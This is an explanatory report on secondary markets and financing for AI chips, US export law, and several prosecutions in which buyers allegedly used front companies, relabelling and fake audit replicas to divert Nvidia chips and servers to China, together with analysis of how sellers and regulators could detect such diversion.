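A chip-backed loan works like a car loan. The borrower pledges the chips, often through a separate company set up to hold them, and the lender can take them if the borrower stops paying. Barkr puts the usual term at three to five years, with larger repayments early so that the debt shrinks faster than the chips lose value. The cloud company CoreWeave's 2023 loan of $2.3 billion against its H100s became the model for later loans. Much larger sums may follow. In August 2026 Nvidia announced agreements in principle with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026).

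Some financiers lease out AI chips. Nvidia reportedly invested $2 billion in a company that buys chips and leases them to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up rented clusters and subletting them, so the company renting the chips may not be the final user.

Unlike most other parties in the secondary market, lenders have a commercial reason to know where their collateral is. Barkr reports that some loan contracts require a live data feed so that the lender can confirm remotely that the chips are running, which would help expose a borrower who secretly sold them. But the feed does not necessarily identify who is using the chips, and the lender has no commercial reason to track them once the borrower has repaid the loan.

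If the borrower fails, the lender can often recover more money by leaving the chips where they are. A $5 billion loan to xAI in June 2025 gave the lenders the right to take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it to other AI companies until the lenders recovered their money. McNulty doubts that they would want to, because the cluster's value depends on the engineers who keep it working. A lender can also sell the whole installation to another operator. Barkr values chips in a working data centre with secure power well above the same chips in a warehouse, so breaking up a cluster and selling the parts should be a last resort.

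Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects many smaller cloud companies to fail and lenders to recover their money mainly from the sites and their grid connections. He bases this partly on a 57 per cent fall in H100 rents between late 2023 and October 2025, but rents have since recovered from that low. His forecast therefore looks too pessimistic about the chips, at least while the shortage lasts. All of this rests on contract terms and predictions, because well-documented forced sales of large AI clusters are hard to find.

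A forced sale would be risky for oversight. Barkr warns lenders that export controls lower the price a quick sale can fetch by ruling out lawful sales to China, and that standard valuations often ignore this. A liquidator with thousands of chips to sell quickly may know little about export rules, and a front company buying for a customer in China could afford to outbid everyone else.

### What the law asks of a reseller

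An American who sells a used chip to another American needs no export licence and does not have to report the sale or find out who owns the buyer. But the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, forbid anyone to sell a controlled item knowing that somebody is about to export it unlawfully. "Knowledge" includes awareness that an unlawful export is highly probable, and deliberately ignoring the facts is no defence. If a buyer in New Jersey ships eight H100s to Shenzhen, the person who sold them has therefore probably broken no export rule, unless there were signs of the plan.

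The exporter must work out whether the destination and the recipient require a licence, obtain one if so, declare the shipment and keep records for five years. The rules depend on a chip's performance, so its age makes no difference. A used A100 or H100 would fall within the performance limits of the January 2026 policy on sales to China, but the policy's conditions, such as a cap tied to the maker's American sales, suit a manufacturer much better than someone selling off used servers.

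US export rules still apply to a chip when it is outside the United States. An owner in Germany who sells one to a buyer in another country, or to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, may need a US licence even if no American takes part in the sale. German and EU export rules may apply too. An owner who bought the chip from a local dealer could easily be unaware of the US requirement.

Few people can notice a breach. Customs officers may notice one if an accurate export declaration is filed, and Nvidia may find out if the new owner asks for support. The new marketplaces do some vetting. Compute Exchange says it uses qualified suppliers, and Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* advertises "verified counterparties". These checks may establish that a seller has the chips and a buyer can pay, but they do not necessarily show where the chips will be a year later. A chip can also stay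 in use for longer than its records are kept, since five years of records would not cover the working life of Microsoft's V100s.

### The case against heavier rules

Used chips let people with less money do AI research and run AI services. At Hashrate Index's median prices, a refurbished eight-chip H100 server costs about $78,000, or 24 per cent, less than a new one. Buyers of A100s include universities, regional cloud companies and businesses running smaller models, according to Barkr. Resale also keeps working machines from being scrapped, and their owners can use the proceeds to pay for new ones.

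Rules that applied to every sale would mostly burden people doing nothing wrong. A university selling eight old A100s would have to investigate its buyer, and might decide to scrap them instead. Smugglers would lie on the forms. Compliance costs would also reduce the resale value of chips, which would make loans secured by them more expensive.

These arguments are good ones against covering every sale, but weaker against rules for large lots. A sale of several thousand chips is worth tens of millions of dollars and both sides will already have lawyers, so asking the seller to establish who owns the buyer and where the chips will go would add little to the cost. Smugglers could split their orders to avoid the rules, but that would take more time and involve more sellers who might become suspicious.

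The benefit would also vary by chip. The top price Tom's Hardware reported for an A100 server in China in June 2026 was about $10,000 a chip, assuming the server held eight. That is close to the price of an A100 elsewhere, so smuggling one would have earned little. Newer chips offered much larger profits.

### Prices and bulk orders as warning signs

Falling used prices might be a warning, because owners who struggle to sell become less choosy about buyers. But *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that each new generation of chips also lowers the price of the old one, and that a glut can make used prices collapse. Prices may even fall because enforcement is working, as in November 2026, when sellers had to find other buyers for B300s they had meant for Chinese customers.

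Rising prices are no easier to interpret, because smugglers buying up stock and an ordinary shortage would both push prices up. Barkr's index rose by 7.65 per cent in March 2026, its largest monthly increase, when lawful customers were struggling to find chips to rent. The data are also noisy. The most expensive refurbished H100 server in Hashrate Index's sample costs 1.73 times as much as the cheapest.

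Unusually large orders seem a more promising warning sign, but size alone is weak evidence. Compute Exchange reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, some from startups. The New York Times documented a shipment of about 2,000 chips from Hong Kong, which would have been an ordinary order size at Compute Exchange.

The seller would learn more by asking where the buyer will plug the chips in. The 9,600 A100s on eBay could together draw almost four megawatts, before counting cooling or the rest of the servers, and a genuine user should be able to name a data centre with that much power. A buyer who cannot may still be honest, since refurbishers buy stock before they have a customer. A legitimate cloud company may also well have chips sitting in a warehouse, because Barkr estimates that about half of the data centres planned for 2026 are running late. The seller could ask for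 the site's address and the date when its power will be available, then check both with the site's operator.

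## Front companies in the United States

A buyer in Shenzhen who wants restricted chips can get an American company to order them. The sale is then between two companies in the United States, so it needs no export licence. BIS examines a buyer only when somebody applies for a licence, so no official looks at who is buying, who is paying or what the chips are for. Only the seller checks the buyer, relying mostly on information the buyer supplies.

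Officials first learn of the chips when the chips are exported. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS agent, exporters must file a declaration for any shipment that is worth $2,500 or more or that needs a licence. The exporter or its shipping agent describes the goods and states their destination and whether they need a licence. Lying on the form is a crime, but customs officers will usually discover a lie only if they have a reason to open the box.

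The best documented scheme of this kind is in Houston, where the buyer has pleaded guilty.

### Hao Global's orders

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, near Houston, owned Hao Global, a company that had been dormant since 2014. In October 2024 it began ordering AI chips. It agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160,815,000, or about $22,900 each, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The criminal complaints do not name the seller. In March 2026 The Wire China, a news magazine, identified the seller as Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina.

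The first order was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each carry up to eight chips, for a total of $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

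The second order was larger, at $55.6 million for 300 baseboards. Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user, and exports to Thailand did not then need a licence. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to court documents cited in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* (2025).

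Hao Global nevertheless arranged another pickup from the same supplier on 14 March. Perhaps Lenovo did not know about the detention, or did not see it as a reason to stop. Investigators may also have let the delivery go ahead so they could follow it.

Hao Global should have failed a fairly simple check. Its listed business addresses were vacant office suites in Sugar Land, and the company had been inactive for a decade before it ordered $160 million of hardware. Lenovo could also have asked which data centre would house the chips, since seven thousand of them draw almost five megawatts. A reseller could answer that the data centre belongs to its customer, but Lenovo would then have a customer in Thailand to check as well.

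Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The company said it has a rigorous compliance programme and cooperated fully with the authorities. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Its account still illustrates the problem, because a seller that treats a sale as domestic has less reason to ask where the chips will go next.

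The orders also provide better evidence of what smugglers pay. Hao Global paid about $22,900 a chip, close to the $25,000 that Epoch AI lists for the 2,000 chips shipped from Hong Kong in April 2024 and far below the $37,500 in the other deal with known prices. The comparison is imperfect because baseboards come without the rest of the server, but the higher of the two mark-ups, about $26,500 a chip, looks more plausible than it did from those two deals alone.

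### The relabelling warehouses

After the Atlanta detention, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Most of what is known about these warehouses comes from the complaints against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who deny the charges.

An American logistics company received the pallets for a Chinese client. The client's orders gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but, unusually, did not describe the contents. Workers then covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. From March to May 2025, a shipping company in New York declared exports of "adapters" to an air freight facility near Toronto and stated that they needed no licence. It left the export classification field blank. Investigators believe the chips went on to Hong Kong and mainland China.

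The export declarations named a Colorado company as the exporter. BIS agents who went to its address found a shared office where nobody had heard of it, and they could not identify any valid bank account or business activity. The shipping company could have learned most of this with a phone call. In practice, the shipping company dealt with an employee of a technology company in Shenzhen, whose name appeared on the shipping documents.

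A tip exposed the warehouses. On 10 May 2025 agents were told about pallets of Nvidia chips in New Jersey that were bound for China. The same day they interviewed the logistics company's representative, who had photographed the goods. Two days later an undercover agent watched workers changing the labels, and one of them said the change was for "export purposes". BIS removed the chips on 13 May. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart" and pointed to a bill in Congress that would pay people for such reports.

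The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered $1 million for their return. On 27 May six inspectors checked the boxes against a list, and someone wired the money to a government-controlled account. BIS agents were waiting when three lorries came for the goods the next morning.

BIS valued the goods at about $30.3 million. They included 91 baseboards of H200s, which would carry 728 chips, and more than 50 boards and servers with A100s. Hsu had not supplied all of them. Delivery papers in the warehouse named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller of some, and one invoice was for 100 H200s supposedly sold to an Australian company. Several American sellers had therefore supplied the same network, and each saw only its own sales.

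### Two guilty pleas and two denials

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. The US Department of Justice made the pleas public in December in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violations. He has agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but The Wire China's 1 March account mentions no sentence.

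Gong owns a small technology company in New York. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to smuggle, which carries up to ten years in prison. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a statement by another BIS agent, reports that one worker said Gong had sent him on four or five relabelling jobs and paid him in cash or by cheque. The worker suspected that "it was not a good thing", but said Gong had never told him why the labels had to be changed. The worker's account connects Gong to the relabelling but is much weaker evidence that Gong knew where the chips were going.

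Yuan runs a data-centre services company in Virginia, a subsidiary of a larger company in Beijing. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. They allege that he joined the conspiracy only on 21 May 2025, after BIS had taken the chips. At least four of the six inspectors worked for his company, and he allegedly agreed that they should not mention China. He also allegedly helped plan a false account of who owned the goods. In a document about that plan, a colleague described a second Colorado company, which claimed the goods, as a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS".

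In his messages, Yuan asked colleagues to decide what to tell the authorities "based on the facts" and later warned that changing the paperwork would look obvious. Prosecutors think he was worried about whether the lie would work, but his lawyers could argue that he was resisting it.

The complaint also connects Yuan to 85 A100s worth about $663,000, which his company stored in its Virginia office. The chips then went to a New Jersey warehouse whose staff told BIS that they handled only imports. The packing slip first listed a buyer in Germany, but within days of the agents' visit, the papers listed one in Taiwan. An employee of the Shenzhen company had registered the German buyer using his Chinese passport. A seller or freight company might have found this by looking up the registration, but a signed statement from the buyer would not have revealed it.

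Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and were due to face a jury in Houston. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to produce internal White House records about the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. In June 2026 he withdrew that demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Officials had announced the charges on the same day that President Trump said H200s could go to China. The policy change does not make earlier unlicensed exports lawful, but it makes the case more awkward for the government.

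### How many of the 7,000 chips reached China

Accounts of the case use several easily confused totals, including three that are close to $50 million but measure different things. A separate announcement by the US Department of Justice specifies that one of the three includes cash as well as chips.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $160.8 million (7,032 chips) | Chips that Hao Global agreed to buy | Click2Houston |
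| At least $60 million | Chips that Hao Global bought from its main supplier | Fox |
| About $50 million | Technology that reached China, by investigators' estimate | Click2Houston |
| More than $50 million | Payments from China that funded the scheme | US Department of Justice |
| More than $50 million | Nvidia products and cash that agents seized | US Department of Justice |
| About $30.3 million | Goods that BIS detained from the New Jersey warehouse | Fox |

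The $160 million figure covers both exports and attempted exports. Investigators say they prevented about $100 million of chips from leaving the country, but the chips and cash they seized were worth only a little more than half of that. The rest was probably hardware that Hao Global had ordered but never received.

Another reported figure is 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, which would fill exactly 222 baseboards. At the average price Hao Global paid, those chips would have cost about $41 million, while $50 million would have bought almost 2,200. The two figures are consistent if the $50 million is what the Chinese buyers paid, or about $28,000 per chip. On either figure, between a quarter and a third of the chips Hao Global sought reached China.

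Even the full 7,000 chips would be few compared with the hundreds of thousands that the largest AI companies use. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like this could still supply research institutions or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users and says China has more than enough domestic chips for that purpose.

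### An estate agency in Tampa

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled Janford Realtor, a Florida company, and used it to buy Nvidia chips for customers in China. The company was an estate agency in name but never took part in a property deal, Gerut (2025) reported in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. Ho, Li and two others, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, face charges that include smuggling and money laundering.

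According to the indictment, the group exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* (2025) reports that the accused allegedly received more than $3.8 million from China and used false papers and fake contracts to hide the destination. Neither Gerut nor Fox Business reports what first drew the agents' attention.

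The buyer's name alone should have prompted questions, but some of the chips allegedly came from a seller who was in on the scheme. Prosecutors describe Raymond as the owner of an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products. If they are right, a rule requiring distributors to know their customers would have achieved little, because this one already knew its customer. Someone further up the supply chain would have had to ask where the distributor's stock was going.

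Raymond did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Corvex, a cloud company that had been about to hire him, said it had no part in the activities and had withdrawn its offer. In May 2026 the government was seeking a forfeiture order, which would let it keep the 50 H200s (Fortune, 2026).

### ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China without licences. Their company, ALX Solutions, was founded in 2022, shortly after the export controls took effect, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2025). Prosecutors counted at least 21 shipments to Singapore and Malaysia.

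*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) notes that the recipients there were freight forwarders, companies that arrange transport for other people's goods. A freight forwarder has no use of its own for an H100, so the recipient named on the papers could not be the user. ALX's age was another warning sign, although many honest companies also started trading in AI chips around that time.

Agents searched ALX's office in the summer of 2025 and seized the two founders' phones. The US Department of Justice says the phones contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US export law. The charges are allegations, and both defendants are presumed innocent. Nvidia said the case showed that smuggling is "a nonstarter", according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. That is hard to accept if the prosecutors are right that the exports went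 on for almost three years. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators reconstructed the route afterwards from shipping and payment records.

Earthmade Computer is a newer and much larger case. Agents arrested the owner of this California server business on 1 October 2026, accusing him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false statements about who would use them. The owner faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). As of early December, the $300 million was still only the prosecutors' figure.

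The $300 million total is a poor guide to the computing power involved. It would buy about 13,000 H100s at the price Hao Global paid, but it covers whole servers, with chips ranging from A100s and H100s down to RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards (Connor, 2026, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*). Gaming cards are also harder to monitor at the point of sale, because shops sell them to the public and have no reason to ask who the end user is.

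Checking Earthmade's business would probably have revealed less than checking Janford's. A company that deals in servers has an obvious reason to buy chips for them, and even a very large order might have looked like a sign that the business was doing well. The seller would have had to investigate the customers in Malaysia and Singapore, but a server business may well want to keep its customers' names from its supplier.

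In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted 14 defendants across five prosecutions, including those in Houston and Tampa and one involving Supermicro servers. It reported guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence, but did not identify the case in which that decision was made, so the decision should not be counted against any particular prosecution. Losing evidence can also severely weaken a case without showing that the accused did nothing wrong.

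### When a check stopped the sale

Sellers sometimes catch suspicious buyers. In a separate case, prosecutors allege that a defendant named English ordered servers in October 2023 for a supposed user in Thailand. The California company that made the chips for 600 of those servers reviewed the order in February 2024 and could not verify the user, according to the US Department of Justice. The purchase was not completed.

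In April 2024 English allegedly returned to the same server company on behalf of a second Thai firm, asked for 500 more servers and signed a certificate naming that firm as the user. The check had stopped an earlier order but hadn't prevented English from trying again. Registering another company is cheap, so a seller also needs to record who is behind a failed order and check later orders against that record. Other sellers would need the same information, but a company might hesitate to share it about a customer it only suspects.

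In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences. Officials could then examine an order like Hsu's second one, if the exporter declared it honestly. But the rule exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both American companies on paper, and a similar company could try to claim the exemption unless BIS checks who owns and funds it as well as its registered address. The rule also does not cover the first sale, from one American company to another.

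## Server makers and Asian intermediaries

Lenovo says that Hao Global deceived it. Supermicro, a California company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, says it was also deceived, in a far larger set of sales, but prosecutors in New York believe that insiders were among those who deceived it. They accuse one of its founders and the head of its Taiwan office of helping a buyer in Southeast Asia send servers to China. The founder denies the charges. A contractor charged with him has pleaded guilty.

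### The buyer in Southeast Asia

On 19 March 2026 the US government unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors refer to their employer only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro (2026) confirmed the same day that all three were associated with the company.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment and describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of the buyer, a Southeast Asian company, what to order. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants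 and the buyer's executives allegedly wrote false records presenting the buyer as the end user, so that Supermicro would keep approving its orders. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence to send the servers to China.

Prosecutors identify the buyer only as "Company-1". It was already Supermicro's 11th largest customer in the fiscal year ending June 2024, when it brought in $99.7 million, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. If the buyer spent $2.5 billion over the calendar years 2024 and 2025, as prosecutors say, then about $2.4 billion of that must have been spent in the 18 months after June 2024, at roughly 16 times the earlier annual rate. Many honest cloud companies were also growing fast at the time, but few can have grown that much without data centres that someone could inspect.

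The buyer's purchases from Supermicro in those two years totalled $2.5 billion, and news reports often wrongly give this as the value of the servers smuggled. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of what it bought went to China, but the only value they give for servers that got there is at least $510 million, for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only servers assembled in the United States. The total smuggled could therefore be anywhere between the two figures, and estimates of all smuggling depend heavily on which one they use.

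The number of servers is also uncertain. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" when announcing the charges, but that looks like an understatement. Supermicro servers in another order, from December 2023, averaged about $266,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,900 servers, containing some 15,000 chips. The real number may be lower, because servers with the newer B200 cost more.

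The AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 13 May 2025, probably explains the timing of the $510 million in sales. In January, when the government announced the rule, Liaw allegedly texted an executive at the buyer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he allegedly promised to ship 512 B200s by February. The deadline may have sped up the sales even though the government never enforced the rule.

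### What prosecutors say each man did

Liaw founded Supermicro with two others in 1993. He left after an accounting scandal in 2018, came back as an adviser in 2021 and had rejoined the board by the end of 2023. At the time of the charges he was also senior vice president for business development. Prosecutors say he directed the sales, pressed the buyer to order, kept in touch with the brokers and worked with Chang to remove holds that Supermicro's compliance staff had placed on shipments.

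Some of the messages attributed to Liaw are ambiguous. A salesman with an honest customer would also want to ship before new rules took effect. In August 2025, when a broker sent him a link to an announcement of arrests for chip smuggling, he allegedly replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis. An exchange from March 2025 is harder to explain. The buyer's executive sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured the executive and went back to asking about orders. Prosecutors also say that the defendants and others discussed where in China the servers would go. If messages presented at trial show that Liaw took part in those discussions, he will struggle to argue that he did not know the servers were going to China.

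Chang was general manager of Supermicro's Taiwan office, although the company calls him a sales manager. In *United States v. Liaw*, prosecutors accuse him mainly of getting the buyer through Supermicro's checks. He could deal with the compliance staff as a colleague, which no outside smuggler could have done.

Prosecutors call Sun, a contractor, a broker and "fixer". They allege that he arranged orders, organised the warehouses before inspections, and posed as an employee of the buyer's law firm when a federal officer came to ask questions.

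### How the buyer passed its inspections

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The table lists each check and the response prosecutors allege.

| Date | Check | Alleged response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
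| As orders grew | Compliance staff put shipments on hold | Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds | *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* |
| Not stated | Supermicro's review of whether the buyer had enough data-centre space | Chang helped produce false leases | *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* |
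| Late 2024 | First company audit | Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff | Gerut |
| August 2025 | Second, stricter company audit, which recorded 2,107 servers in three warehouses | Sun and Chang filled the warehouses with non-working replicas | Gerut |
| December 2025 | BIS inspection | Sun and a broker altered identifying labels and set out replicas again | Department of Justice |

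The August audit failed partly because Supermicro's compliance worker, according to prosecutors, was off site during the count, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. When Sun reported that the audit had gone smoothly, Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

A more careful auditor might still have been fooled. The servers were boxed in a warehouse, so a visitor could count them and read their labels without learning whether they worked. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have been a much harder test. The buyer also had time to prepare. Sun expected to need about 100 people to fill the warehouses, which would hardly be possible before an unannounced visit.

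At $266,000 each, the 2,107 servers counted in the audit would be worth about $560 million, less than a quarter of what the buyer spent over the two years. This gap proves nothing by itself, because some of the purchases came after August and the audit may have covered only certain orders. But an auditor with the sales records could have asked for the location of every server Supermicro had delivered, then visited the sites where those not counted in the audit were supposedly running.

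It was also odd that so many servers were in storage. If each of the 2,107 servers had eight chips, there would be almost 17,000 chips in total. At the October 2025 rental rate of $1.70 an hour for an H100, leaving them unused would cost about $690,000 a day in lost rent. A cloud company might accept that for a while if its data centre was late, as many were, but this buyer had leases to show that it had the space. The obvious next step was to telephone the landlords, because the leases could have been forged, as could any floor plans supplied with them.

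BIS's inspection in December was supposed to be independent of Supermicro's, but it was only partly so. The government officer did not answer to a sales executive, but went to a warehouse rented by the same buyer and looked at the same kind of evidence. According to the Department of Justice, some of the replicas had already been through the August audit. A second inspection adds little when the inspector is shown the same things that fooled the first one.

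It is less clear than many accounts suggest that the December visit failed. Prosecutors describe an "attempt" to pass it, and their summary does not say that the officer was deceived. EconoTimes reported that a surveillance camera recorded Sun and the broker at work on 18 December, the day before the inspection. The indictment three months later included both the footage and Sun's alleged lies to the officer. The visit may therefore have given investigators some of their best evidence, though it came much too late to stop the shipments of that spring.

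### A guilty plea, a denial and a fugitive

Sun and Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro cofounder, consultant plead not guilty in US AI chip diversion case*). Sun changed his plea on 8 October. He admitted four counts of conspiracy, which were to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The original indictment had only the first three counts, which carry maximum sentences of 20, five and five years respectively.

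As Constantin (2026) reported at the time in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after Sun appeared in court. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, two of his bank accounts are frozen, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

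Sun's plea settles only his own guilt, but it considerably strengthens the case against Liaw, because a witness who took part can explain what the messages meant. Liaw's lawyers will no doubt argue that Sun has strong reason to please the prosecutors, especially as his sentencing comes after Liaw's scheduled trial date.

The court released Liaw on a $5 million bond and originally set his trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. In June his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for documents in a criminal investigation, and argued that the company's response might contain material useful to the defence. The judge postponed the trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). EconoTimes reported in December that Liaw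 was due in court on 3 May 2027, so the trial may have been postponed again. Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

The Washington Times (2026) suggested that the easing of H200 controls could make the case hard to prosecute. But as in the Houston case, the change does not make earlier exports legal, and the B200 is too powerful to qualify for it.

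Prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun on the day of the announcement, and Liaw resigned from the board the next day. In a letter to stakeholders, its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the company had been deceived. Its independent directors opened an investigation in April with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, but that statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior leader until March.

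Prosecutors' account partly supports the company, because they say the defendants set out to deceive its compliance staff. But under US law a company can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work and for its benefit, and Supermicro received the revenue. The subpoena shows that investigators still wanted documents from the company in June, but not that they suspect the company itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Supermicro declined to comment beyond its press release on the internal investigation.

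In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. It had sent servers and parts there six times between 2001 and 2003 through a distributor in Dubai, and BIS said that its senior director of strategic sales knew, or had reason to know, of the embargo. The company paid about $455,000 in three penalties, which, according to a sentencing memo, were sufficient to deter others. Officials charged none of the founders. Supermicro had set up an export control programme before the charges arrived, so the compliance staff who held up shipments in 2024 were in a sense a result of that case. A 20-year-old offence is not fair evidence about Liaw, but it shows that selling through a distributor in a permitted country was a familiar way around an embargo long before there was demand for AI chips.

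### Prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to customers in China. The accused include employees of Supermicro and a Taiwan-based senior manager at Nvidia, whom the prosecutors call the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

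The case involves 130 servers with B300 chips, and prosecutors allege that 74 of them entered China. At eight chips each, those 74 would hold 592 chips, a small number compared with the Supermicro sales in New York. In April 2026, such a server sold for about $1 million in China and about $550,000 elsewhere. At those prices, the difference on the 74 servers would be about $33 million before costs. The defendants, like Liaw, are presumed innocent.

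The Keelung case matters more for who the accused are than for how many servers were involved. Much of the world's AI hardware passes through Taiwan, where Nvidia and the server makers have staff who know which customers are waiting for which machines. American prosecutors can charge people in Taiwan but cannot easily arrest them, as they have found with Chang. Taiwanese prosecutors can make those arrests, so their willingness to bring a case like this one is more useful than another indictment in New York would be.

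Singapore took a different legal route, charging three men with fraud in February 2025. Prosecutors alleged that the men had lied to suppliers about who would end up with the servers. K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs and law minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that Singapore did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Prosecutors put the transactions at about $390 million. In March 2025 the court adjourned the case while the investigation continued. The article that worried Liaw's contact the same month may well have been about these arrests.

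A fraud charge has a practical advantage for Singapore, which has no duty to enforce another country's export controls. Prosecutors need to prove only that the buyer lied to the supplier, not that the servers reached China. But the charge depends on the supplier having been deceived, so a defendant could contest it if the supplier's own managers knew the truth, as prosecutors allege of Liaw and Chang.

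### The purchase through Thailand

A week after announcing the charges against Liaw, American prosecutors unsealed another indictment involving what seem to be Supermicro servers. The defendants are Tommy Shad English, who runs a technology distributor in Georgia, Matthew Kelly, who runs a consultancy in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng, whose Hong Kong company supposedly sells fitness electronics. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identified Supermicro from a model number on a purchase order in the court papers. Prosecutors have not named Supermicro or accused it of anything.

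In this case, English allegedly ordered servers for a user in Thailand and the seller turned him away. The purchase order in the indictment is for 232 servers at a total of $61,788,560. The Justice Department's own account mentions 600 servers, so the order may have been one part of a larger request. CRN also describes the second attempt, in April 2024, as a request for 500 H100 chips, whereas the Justice Department counted 500 servers, which would hold eight times as many chips.

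Nvidia told CRN that the case shows "our due diligence process works well", because the buyers failed its checks and received no chips from it. The court papers support the central claim. Nvidia's employees expressed suspicions about the sale, and Supermicro then put the order on hold and returned the money English had paid. Nobody alleges that the servers left the United States.

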